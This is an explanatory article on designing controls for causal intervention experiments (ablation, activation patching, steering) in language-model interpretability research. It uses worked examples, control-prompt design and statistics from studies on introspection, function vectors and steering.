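# Controls for causal intervention experiments on language models

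## What does an intervention on a language model measure, and what can mislead it?

In a causal intervention experiment on a language model, researchers change the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and measure how the output changes. These experiments are a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. A typical claim is that some part of the network retrieves a landmark's location, based on evidence that changing this part changes the answer. But the answer can also change for other reasons, such as general damage to the model or a lucky choice of example. A control is a comparison that distinguishes the proposed reason from another possible one.

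### The parts of a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds something to the stream and leaves the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe two additions per layer. One comes from the attention heads, which move information between token positions. The other comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately:

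stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Because the layer works by addition, researchers can remove or swap one term and let the rest of the computation run on as usual.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token. Experimenters often track a logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability for exploratory work. A component that adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, but it adds roughly the same amount to the logit difference in both cases.

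### Three ways to intervene

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the small model GPT-2 completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Some attention heads raise the score of the right name. Researchers can ablate one of these heads to test how much the answer depends on it.

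Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda's example starts from "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one activation, such as the MLP output in one layer, with the saved Louvre version. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that activation carried something that differs between the two prompts. Repeating this for every layer shows where the swap has the largest effect.

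Steering changes an activation *h* in the residual stream to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made such a vector by recording Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a comparison prompt. With the vector added, the model reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. This was a selected example, and across many concepts the model succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

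### A prompt pair is already a control

The Colosseum prompt is in English, concerns the Colosseum, and calls for a location. Ablating a component will hurt the answer if the component matters for any of these. Patching from the Louvre prompt is more selective because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. Components that handle English grammar receive much the same input in both runs, so swapping their outputs should have little effect.

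Changing the partner prompt changes what patching tests. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "Il Colosseo è dentro", which keeps the landmark and changes the language, so patching locates where the model represents the prompt's language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" keeps both the landmark and the language, so patching locates the part that determines which attribute the model recalls. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, therefore uses two kinds of partner. One changes the symbol that marks the correct option, and the other changes the option's content. A component could matter a great deal for the symbol and hardly at all for the content, and reporting only that "patching this layer changes the answer" would hide that difference.

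The direction of copying also matters. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activations were necessary to keep "Rome" on top. Putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run tests whether they are sufficient to restore "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either component is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, but restoring either one brings the answer back. So a patch with no effect in one direction is weak evidence that the component is unused.

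### The effect as a contrast

Whatever the type of intervention, the quantity of interest is a difference between two runs on the same prompt:

effect = output with the intervention − output without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untouched Colosseum run gives "Rome" a logit of 15 and "Paris" a logit of 9. The logit difference is 6. After the patch "Rome" has 11 and "Paris" 13, a difference of −2. The effect is −2 − 6 = −8. (Barez and colleagues subtract the other way round, so a drop in performance has a positive sign in their survey.)

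Researchers can measure an intervention's causal effect on a single prompt directly, by running the model on that prompt with and without the intervention. A doctor has to compare different patients, because one patient cannot both take a drug and not take it at the same moment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the idealised case, in which the input and the intervention fully determine every activation and output. The intervention is then the only difference between the two runs, so it causes the whole change in the output. Randomness enters when researchers sample prompts from a larger set, because the effect varies from prompt to prompt.

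An intervention on a language model supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. If replacing an activation makes the model refuse, the experimenter may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism. A result from a single run also does not carry over to other prompts without further assumptions.

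If we copy the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, the model will give exactly the Louvre output. This patch causes the largest effect patching can have, but it doesn't show where the model looks up a landmark's location. It would be wrong to conclude that the fact is stored where we patched, because the copied vector already contains the result of all the earlier layers' work.

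Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. In an example they take from neuroscience, temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions downstream. In language models, ablation can instead understate a head's contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 result in which this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. A measured effect therefore combines what the component did with how the rest of the network responded to its loss.

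Steering has the same limitation. Barez and colleagues treat a successful steering experiment as evidence of influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism. This is because the added vector may affect several features at once or act on the output by a route the model does not normally use.

### Six rival explanations

When "Paris" overtakes "Rome", the landmark may be the cause, but the experimenter has to rule out at least six other explanations. The examples in the table are invented.

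| Rival explanation | How it could arise | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| General disruption | The patch damages the computation, and "Rome" loses its lead as it would after any damage | Control interventions: changes of the same size and in the same place that lack the property under test |
| Shift in answering style | The model now says "yes" to "Is the Colosseum in Paris?", but also to "Is the moon made of cheese?" | Control prompts: questions whose answers should stay the same if the proposed explanation is right |
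| Peculiar prompt pair | The patch works for the Colosseum and the Louvre but not for the Alhambra and the Kremlin | Many prompt pairs, in several wordings |
| Chance or selection | One head out of a thousand has a large effect by luck, and the experimenter reports that head | Fresh prompts for the final test, and the same search on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism, such as an untrained network |
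| Numerical or sampling noise | "Rome" and "Paris" are almost tied, and the answer flips on a second identical run | Repeated runs with nothing changed, which give the noise floor |
| Quirk of one trained model | The patch works in layer 15 here, but in layer 9 of a model trained from other starting weights | The same experiment on other checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and training runs |

A logit difference makes disruption easy to underrate. In the invented numbers above, a patch that wrecked the computation and left both cities with a logit of 10 would reduce the difference to 0. That is an effect of −6, three-quarters of the −8 that looked like a swap of landmarks. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of the same problem when a patch is supposed to restore the right answer. Indiscriminate damage lowers the score of the wrong answer that the model had favoured, which improves the logit difference.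 They advise checking each answer's score separately.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered 42 yes-or-no questions about causal direction incorrectly. Overwriting the last token's activation in layer 27 with the activation from a matched question corrected 57% of these answers, while using an activation from a randomly chosen question corrected 31%. Any intervention that flips a wrong yes-or-no answer corrects it, so much of the 57% may not depend on the match. Other effects are much larger than those of random controls. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, compared with about 0.001 for random directions of the same length.

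A shift in answering style is a particular danger in experiments that ask a model to report on itself. To check whether the injected vectors simply turned "no" into "yes", Lindsey tried them on unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. The rate of "yes" did not rise. A similar check in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) did find an increase. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, the model always said no without steering, but with steering it said yes in up to 12–16% of cases. It reported real injections at rates of 30–60%, so a push towards "yes" could explain some of those reports but probably not most.

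The wording of a prompt pair can greatly affect what an intervention experiment finds. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the circuit, meaning the set of connected components, that makes a verb agree with its subject. They ran the search separately for each of 1,000 prompts built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing between groups. An experimenter who used only templates from one group would have described a mechanism that the model hardly uses for the other.

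A wide search can produce positive results by chance. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 51 of them even if none matters. Joshi and colleagues warn that without a precise target, even a well-designed metric may give a good score to structure that is no better than a random baseline. A site chosen because an intervention there gave a good result may owe that result partly to chance. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that choosing a site this way biases any test of specificity (how far the target effect exceeds the effect of the controls) at that site.

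Noise matters most when someone draws a conclusion from a single response. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes 42% of the time under injection and 20% of the time without it. One "yes" after an injection is therefore poor evidence that the injection caused it. Rounding adds a smaller amount of noise, because computers round each sum and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. This is normally harmless, but it can change which token is picked when two are nearly tied.

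Even a large effect that passes all of these checks may be specific to one set of weights. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which have the same pretrained base as the ordinary Claude models but different later training. Some of these variants often claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected, which the ordinary models almost never did. Barez and colleagues report that even within a single training run, the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, so heads correctly identified at one checkpoint may be the wrong ones at the next.

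## Would a different intervention of the same size have done the same?

An intervention changes the property under study, but it also moves the model's activations away from where they would otherwise have been. A control intervention moves the activations by the same amount without changing the property. If the controls change the output about as much as the target intervention does, the property probably had little to do with the result.

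| Control intervention | What the experimenter does | What it rules out if its effect is much smaller |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Runs the same prompts untouched | The model would have behaved this way anyway |
| Random direction | Adds a random vector as long as the steering vector | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Orthogonal direction | Does the same, after removing any overlap with the steering vector | As above, with no accidental share of the target in the control |
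| Another task's vector | Builds a vector by the same recipe for a different behaviour and rescales it | Any vector made this way has the effect |
| Activation from a different item | Patches from a prompt with the same format and other content | Overwriting this site with any realistic activation has the effect |
| Matched random heads | Ablates the same number of other heads in the same layers | Losing any heads from these layers has the effect |
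| All heads in the layer | Ablates every head there | Nothing by itself; it gives a maximum for comparison |

### Matching the push

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics, such as body positions during a question about probability. In 7.4% of responses, the model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. In the untouched run, without steering, it did so in none of 7,892 responses, so the restarts were not simply a habit of the model on these prompts.

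McKenzie and colleagues then looked for the internal features behind the restarts, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ablating 26 chosen features cut the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Random features make a fair comparison only if they are about as active as the chosen ones, since removing a feature that is almost always zero rarely changes anything. They therefore matched the random features to the chosen ones for how often and how strongly they fired. Ablating the matched features gave a rate of 4.2%, which is within the error of the original 3.8%.

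With a steering vector, the size to match is the length of the added vector. If the intervention adds α*v*, where *v* has length 1, the control adds α*r*, where *r* is a random vector also of length 1. A random *r* will have almost no overlap with *v* if the model's activations have many dimensions. The cosine between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averages zero and typically strays from it by about 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions that is 0.02. Inside an attention head with 32 dimensions it is 0.18, and there it is worth removing the overlap explicitly:

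*r*′ = *r* − (*r* · *v*)*v*, rescaled to length 1

Using the same multiplier α does not guarantee interventions of the same size, because the vectors can differ in length. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) also reports the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation, because the same multiplier gave very different relative changes across layers and models.

Srivastav looked in each layer for a direction that separates English from Chinese text, and steered along it. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, the size of the push explains almost none of the effect. Steering English prompts towards Chinese produced output that was 99.4% Chinese characters, while a random push of the same length produced 2.7%. Answers to Chinese prompts were 89.0% Chinese without steering, 86.6% with a random direction, and 0.1% when steered towards English along the language direction.

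### Borrowing an activation from another item

The natural control for activation patching is to patch in an activation from the wrong prompt. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, studied prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning, such as a game in which "small" means "big". The model should then answer "big" when asked for a synonym of "small", but the usual answer, "tiny", still competes. A neutral version of the prompt replaces "small" with a bland word, and in that version "big" has a larger lead over "tiny". Wang copied activations from the neutral run into the original run at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the question. Across five small models, this restored 92% to 106% of the lead that "big" had lost.

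For the control, Wang kept two of these activations and took the one at the new meaning from another item. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and on average the answer was worse than with no patching. In Gemma-2-2B, the matching patch lowered the competitor's logit by 3.7 and left the right answer's almost unchanged. The mismatched patch lowered the competitor's logit by 6.0 but the right answer's by 8.0, which explains the worse result. An experimenter who tracked only the competitor would have concluded that the mismatched patch worked better.

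This control has a weakness, which Wang acknowledges. The other item usually gives its word a different meaning, so the borrowed activation may introduce a wrong answer, which makes the control easy for the real intervention to outperform. A donor prompt that gives the same new meaning to a different word would be a stricter test. The yes-or-no questions in *Causal Tongue-Tie* had the reverse problem, because any flip counted as a correction and so even a randomly chosen donor scored better. Whether a mismatched activation helps or hurts therefore depends partly on how the experiment scores answers, which is worth working out before choosing the donor.

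### Removing other heads from the same layers

When an experiment ablates attention heads, the control heads should come from the same layers as the suspected heads, because layers differ in how much they affect the output. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares the suspected heads in each layer with an equal number of other heads from that layer. It also removes every head in those layers to see how large the effect can get. One test used a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to repeat a code word from earlier in the text. Four heads in its first layer seemed to be responsible for the repetition.

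| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy on the code word | Loss on ordinary text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four suspected heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The loss column shows that removing the four control heads damaged the model's general prediction of text almost as much as removing the four suspects did, yet recall of the code word did not change. General damage therefore cannot explain the drop to 15.1%. Removing the whole layer lowered accuracy only a little further, to 12.9%, so the four suspects account for about 97% of the drop from removing the whole layer.

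The all-heads result is a reference point, not an upper bound, because some heads make the right answer less likely. Removing them together with the helpful heads can partly offset the drop in performance.

Removing matched heads can also lower accuracy. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu tested induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after A B … A. Accuracy was 16.1% at the start, 0.85% after removing six selected heads, and 10.6% after removing six random heads from the same layers. By these figures, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy 2.8 times as much as removing the random ones (Xu gives the ratio as about four). The gap was smaller in OLMoE 1B-7B, where removing four selected heads took accuracy from 4.8% to zero and removing four random ones took it to 1.3%. Xu's explanation is that the sampled layers contain many other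 heads related to induction. If that is right, the control group included heads with the property under test, and the comparison understates how specific the selected heads are.

### How many control draws are enough?

Any random control is one draw from a large number of possible ones, and the next draw could behave differently. Suppose the experimenter makes *B* control draws, and *k* of them have an effect at least as strong as the target intervention. The rank p-value is

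p = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If the target intervention is no different from the *B* random controls, it is one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the *B* + 1 interventions is then equally likely to be the strongest, so the probability that the target is the strongest is 1/(*B* + 1). The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself, so the p-value is never zero.

The number of control draws therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. With one draw, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2, even if the target effect is a hundred times larger. With 19 draws, p can reach 1/20, the conventional 5% threshold, but only if no draw matches the target effect. With 99 draws, the minimum is 1/100, and up to four draws can match the target effect before p exceeds 5%.

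A single random draw can mislead, as Xu found when re-testing a control for Pythia 1B. The task was again induction, on 2,000 sequences of random tokens, and the untouched model got 4.05% of them right. Removing the 11 heads that one of Xu's looser screens for induction had selected reduced this to zero. Removing 11 random heads from the same layers raised it to 36.05%, or from 81 correct answers to 721. Taken at face value, this result suggests that these layers might contain heads that suppress induction, and that the control happened to remove them.

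Xu then drew eight more sets of random heads. Accuracy across these eight averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The original draw was the most extreme of the nine. Xu tried to trace the increase to particular heads in that draw, but removing the likely candidates on their own did not reproduce it, and leaving them out of the random set did not eliminate it. Xu found no consistent mechanism and attributed the result mostly to the random draw.

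The formula gives different p-values for the same nine draws depending on what "at least as strong" means, so the experimenter has to decide that in advance. If strength means how far accuracy falls, none of the controls matched the selected heads, which lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, to zero. Then p = 1/10, the lowest value nine draws allow. If strength means the size of the change in either direction, at least two controls had stronger effects than the selected heads, raising accuracy by 24 and 32 points, so p is at least 3/10.

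Xu advises making five or more draws when a control has a large or surprising effect, and accepting a single draw when the effect is small. The second half seems too lenient, because it takes several draws to learn whether one would have been enough. In OLMo 1B, eight extra draws all gave accuracies between 0.75% and 1.95%, so one would have been representative. But in Pythia 1B, a single draw could easily have landed near the baseline, with no sign that other draws reach 28% or 36%.

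Using more prompts does not make up for having too few random draws. An experiment that tries one random direction on 1,000 prompts measures that direction's effect precisely, but it still has *B* = 1 when the question is whether other directions would do the same. Wang went further than most by repeating the patch with 50 random reassignments of activations to the wrong items. In every model, even the best of the 50 left the answer worse than it was before patching, so the rank p-value for each model is 1/51, or about 0.02.

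The floor on the p-value becomes a serious obstacle when a study runs many tests. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, in an analysis that used resampled data and a formula with the same "plus one". With 10,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001. But they ran 1,300 tests, and correcting for that number lowered the first threshold to about 0.00004, so no result could have passed, however large the effect. Testing each of 1,024 heads against its own random controls would run into the same problem. A simple correction requires p-values of at most 0.05/1,024, and therefore at least 20,479 draws per head. Choosing a few heads first and testing only those, on fresh prompts, takes much less compute.

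The formula also assumes that the target had no unfair advantage. If the experimenter tried 50 steering vectors and kept the strongest, comparing it with 19 unselected random directions will make it look better than it is.

### Random pushes with effects of their own

In several recent studies, intervening along a random direction had an effect of its own. The common assumption that it has none, and that the target's effect therefore counts in full, led to a systematic error.

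In the language experiments, for example, the random push had little effect on Qwen 3.5-2B, but random pushes moved some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. Srivastav also found that deleting the language component in the last layer of the 2B model, which adds nothing English, cut the share of Chinese characters in its answers from 89.0% to 17.6%, and interprets this as a fallback to English. If these models tend to lapse into English when something disturbs them, part of any success in steering towards English may come from the disturbance itself. Steering towards Chinese is the more convincing test because it does not have this problem.

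Jung and colleagues steered OLMo-3.1-32B along a direction linked to social events (events that change the relations between characters) while it wrote stories. Another language model then labelled the events in each story. Each condition had 100 stories, and the control was a single random direction orthogonal to the social one. The numbers below are percentage-point changes in the average share of social events.

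| Compared with | Strength | Adding the social direction | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 |
| Random direction | 16 | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| No steering | 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 |
| Random direction | 32 | +33.9 | −24.9 |

Steering with the random direction also lowered the share of social events, by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 points at strength 32. Apparently a push of this size makes the stories less social whatever its direction, or at least this one did. The random push therefore reproduced about a quarter of the apparent effect of subtracting the social direction. The effect of adding the social direction is larger than the comparison with no steering suggests, because it had to offset this decrease.

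All four differences from the random direction are highly significant across stories, but with only one random direction, the rank formula gives p = 1/2. Jung and colleagues describe it as a limited control. Their better evidence is that adding and subtracting the same vector moved the stories in opposite directions. The two interventions are exactly equal in size, and general damage should not depend on the vector's sign.

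Tuning can also make a random direction effective. Most steering adds the same multiple of a vector at every token. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) instead used ten examples of the desired output per task to train a small component in each layer that chooses the strength from the current activation. They compared directions extracted for the intended concept with random ones. The scores are for Qwen2.5-7B, out of 100, averaged over 11 tasks such as translation and step-by-step reasoning.

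| Steering strength | Concept direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 65.1 | 32.0 |
| Learned from context | 86.5 | 72.4 |

A random direction with a learned strength did better than the concept direction with a fixed strength. The training examples evidently supplied much of the information about the task, and the direction was partly just a way to get that information into the model. Anyone who tunes the strength, layer or timing of a steering vector should tune the random controls in the same way. Otherwise the direction's measured advantage includes the benefits of tuning.

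### Why beating a random direction is not enough

A random direction is usually a weak control. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others, and a random vector is spread across all of them. A vector computed from the model's activations lies mostly along the directions that vary a lot, and later layers are more likely to respond to those. It can therefore do more damage than a random vector of the same length.

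This happened when Jung and colleagues tried their method on Gemma-4-31B in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. At a medium strength, adding the social direction lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points, and the labelling model judged 22 of the 30 stories to have degenerated. Subtracting the direction lowered the share by 13.9 points, and 29 stories were judged degenerate. At the two highest strengths, every steered story had degenerated and contained no events. The random direction produced no degenerate stories at the same vector lengths. An experimenter who had only subtracted the social direction and compared the result with the random control would have reported a large and specific reduction in social events. Testing the opposite sign and looking at the stories revealed the damage.

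A stricter control is a vector with the same kind of structure but a different meaning. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used prompts that demonstrate a task by examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations. Shuffling the answers among the examples breaks the demonstration. Adding a "function vector", which they built from the average output of selected attention heads on intact prompts, can restore the right answer. They scored each intervention by how much it raised the right answer relative to an alternative. A score of 1 matches the effect of copying the final token's activations from the intact prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. All vectors in a column of the table have the same length.

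| Vector added | Qwen (present to past tense) | Llama (English to Spanish) |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Three other structured vectors | 0.612 to 0.665 | at most 0.085 |
| A random vector | 0.175 | at most 0.085 |

Both function vectors look specific when compared only with the random vector, but the comparison with structured vectors gives different results in Qwen and Llama. Two of the three structured vectors come from the difference between intact and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success in Qwen is not very surprising. But the third is the function vector of another task, and it worked at least as well as the right one. The function vector's effect in Qwen therefore probably did not come from specifying which task to perform. In Llama, the effect did depend on the task's own vector. The comparison used one task and one layer per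 model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it is not evidence that Llama models in general respond more selectively than Qwen models.

Even the Llama result does not show how the vector works. The function vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the model's activations on a shuffled prompt and on its intact partner. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to that natural length, the scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Copying the real activation from the intact prompt in that one layer also did almost nothing. So the large vector brings out the right answer, but not by restoring the model's normal state at that point. (The model may hold the task in several layers or positions together, which a change at a single site would miss.) Rescaling a vector to its natural length takes little compute and can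 show that an effect depends on unnatural size, which controls of equal length cannot show.

#### Patching through a dormant pathway

An older result shows that patching can mislead in the same way with no unusually large push. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda studied subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along one chosen direction *v*:

*h*′ = *h* + ((*h*_donor − *h*) · *v*) *v*

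Suppose two perpendicular directions, *a* and *b*, each have length 1. The activation's value along *a* is +1 for the Colosseum prompt and −1 for the Louvre prompt, but later layers ignore *a*, so patching it alone has no effect. Later layers do respond to *b*, where a negative value favours "Paris", but its value is 0 on both prompts, so patching *b* alone changes nothing. The model therefore uses neither direction to tell the landmarks apart.

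Suppose we now patch along the diagonal between them, *v* = (*a* + *b*)/√2. The difference between the two activations is −2*a*. Its component along *v* is −√2, so the patch adds −√2*v*, which equals −*a* − *b*. The value along *b* moves from 0 to −1, and the answer changes to "Paris". The patch has turned a difference along *a* into a change along *b*, a pathway that was dormant on both prompts. A random direction would be unlikely to do this, so the diagonal would easily pass a comparison with random directions. Methods that search for the direction with the largest patching effect are liable to find such a direction.

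The three researchers found cases of this in GPT-2 small, including one on the task of completing "John and Mary" sentences. Patching one direction inside an MLP layer changed the answers considerably, although patching the whole layer did very little. That mismatch is a warning sign. In the invented example, too, a full patch would set *a* to −1 and leave *b* at 0, without changing the answer. A more direct check is to split *v* into the part that the layer's output weights ignore and the part they pass on, and to patch only the second. If the effect disappears, it depended on the ignored part. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of the illusion is too broad, because some intuitively correct explanations would also count as illusions. Failing the check is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation is wrong.

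#### Testing what the model does next

The most convincing way to show that an intervention changed the intended variable is to test a further consequence of the change. Shih and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They edited the model's internal value for this bit without changing the written text. The rules of the game then determine what the next state should be if the model uses the edited value.

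When the researchers edited the value along directions they had identified, the model's next state followed from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the game. Edits of the same kind in random directions, or in directions orthogonal to the identified ones, had this effect about 2% of the time. The researchers then kept the edit and changed the upcoming move, and the model's next state changed to match. A vector that only pushed the output towards one answer would have given the same answer whichever move came next.

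For comparison, Shih and colleagues built a function vector for the first version of the game. It produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that hold the bit, so the vector itself was mostly a change to something else. They could not rule out that later layers converted the rest into a change of the bit.

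## Does the intervention also change answers to unrelated prompts?

Researchers can test this by applying the same intervention to a control prompt, a different question whose answer should stay the same. If that answer changes too, the intervention probably did something broader than the explanation implies. A control intervention is a separate check that keeps the original prompt and changes the intervention.

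Control prompts differ in how much they share with the target question. The examples below come from experiments in which researchers add a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" and ask the model, "Do you detect an injected thought?"

| Control prompt | Example | What a rise in "yes" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" | The vector pushes every answer towards "yes", or makes the model less sure of everything |
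| Related fact | "Do you get tired?" | The vector changes how the model answers questions about itself |
| Same wording, false premise | "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" | The wording and the vector together produce "yes", whether or not there is anything to detect |

Prompts closer to the target prompt make stricter tests, but some are so close that their answers should change too. If a patch really makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris, it should also change the model's answer to "What language do people speak near the Colosseum?" The experimenter should therefore write down which answers the explanation predicts will change, and which will stay the same, before running the experiment.

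Early work on editing facts showed why it matters how close the control prompts are to the edit. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a model's weights to alter single facts, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They checked that its answers about neighbouring facts, such as the location of the Louvre, had not changed. In 2023 Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited claim in front of the same neighbouring prompts, and many edits that had looked specific now changed the neighbouring answers. The original control prompts missed this side effect because they never mentioned the edited subject.

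### Asking about an injected thought

For the main experiment, Lindsey built a vector for each of 50 words by comparing the model's activations on prompts like "Tell me about bread" with the average for other words. Adding such a vector to the activations is called concept injection. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. Without an injection, the production Claude models answered no in all 100 trials.

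Lindsey applied the intervention to unrelated questions and found that the rate of "yes" answers did not rise. This check guards against a general push towards agreement and against a loss of confidence that would turn some firm denials into affirmations. At high strengths, the answers became incoherent and were neither "yes" nor "no". This did not happen at the strength used for the main results, but it is worth checking for, because the count of "yes" answers also stays flat when a model has stopped answering the question.

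Lindsey also considered that the vector might push the model to mention bread, and that claiming to detect a thought about bread is an easy way to do so. To test this, another version of the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to the 20% with the original prompt.

### Closer controls on larger samples

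In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. They counted only coherent answers. Both models did best with injections at layer 30, where Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect a thought, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Because these samples are small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

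The first test asked each model 20 direct questions, each with 10 concepts, 15 layers and 5 strengths, for a total of 15,000 trials per model. The steered models rarely said "yes" to questions they had answered "no" to before. The one clear exception in Qwen was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", where the "yes" rate rose to 22.7%. This question may not have been as unrelated as it looked, because when Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. The exception in Llama was "Do snakes have eyelids?", with a "yes" rate of 11.2%.

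Lederman and Mahowald then tried questions much more similar to the target question. In one, the steered model read a transcript of a researcher talking to another AI model and had to judge whether that other model had received an injection, though the transcript gave no evidence either way. At many layers, the steered model said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself, and at some steering strengths it said yes more often. At those layers, the model's claim to detect a thought is poor evidence that it did, even though the point-blank questions had shown little bias.

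The later controls used layers and strengths at which the question about another model got few "yes" answers. They kept the structure of the original prompt, including the statement that half the trials were controls, but asked about something false instead of an injected thought. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it could feel hands in 29% of trials and affirmed the claim about Donald Trump and the cow in 16.3%.

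At these layers, the question about an injected thought drew more "yes" answers than any of the false claims did, so a push towards "yes" probably explains only some of the reports. The questions about hands and the cow can count as independent evidence for this, but the question about another model cannot, because Lederman and Mahowald had used it to choose the layers.

Even that gap has another possible explanation. Lederman and Mahowald note that the model is more willing to affirm something the experimenter could actually do, and an experimenter could plausibly inject a thought but not a sensation of having hands. If the model starts closer to "yes" on the plausible question, the same push toward "yes" will produce more "yes" answers there.

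### A control prompt that changed too much

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald drew a stronger conclusion from the question about another model. At some early layers, Qwen answered yes much more often about itself than about the other model. They took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state rather than only inferring that something had happened.

But the two prompts also differed in length and format, since the original was a short exchange and the control was a long message containing a transcript. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote long versions that asked Qwen about itself, for example by replacing "another AI model" with "yourself". At early layers, Qwen answered "yes" to these about as rarely as it did to the question about another model. The gap apparently came from the prompt's length or something else about the transcript format.

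They then wrote a short prompt in which Qwen had to judge whether a model called "Chat" had received an injection. Qwen answered "yes" far more often than with the long version, though in many cases still significantly less often than when asked about itself. This remaining difference gives some support for direct access, but they now have less confidence in it. A control prompt should differ in only one respect from the prompt it is paired with.

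### Controls for what the report is about

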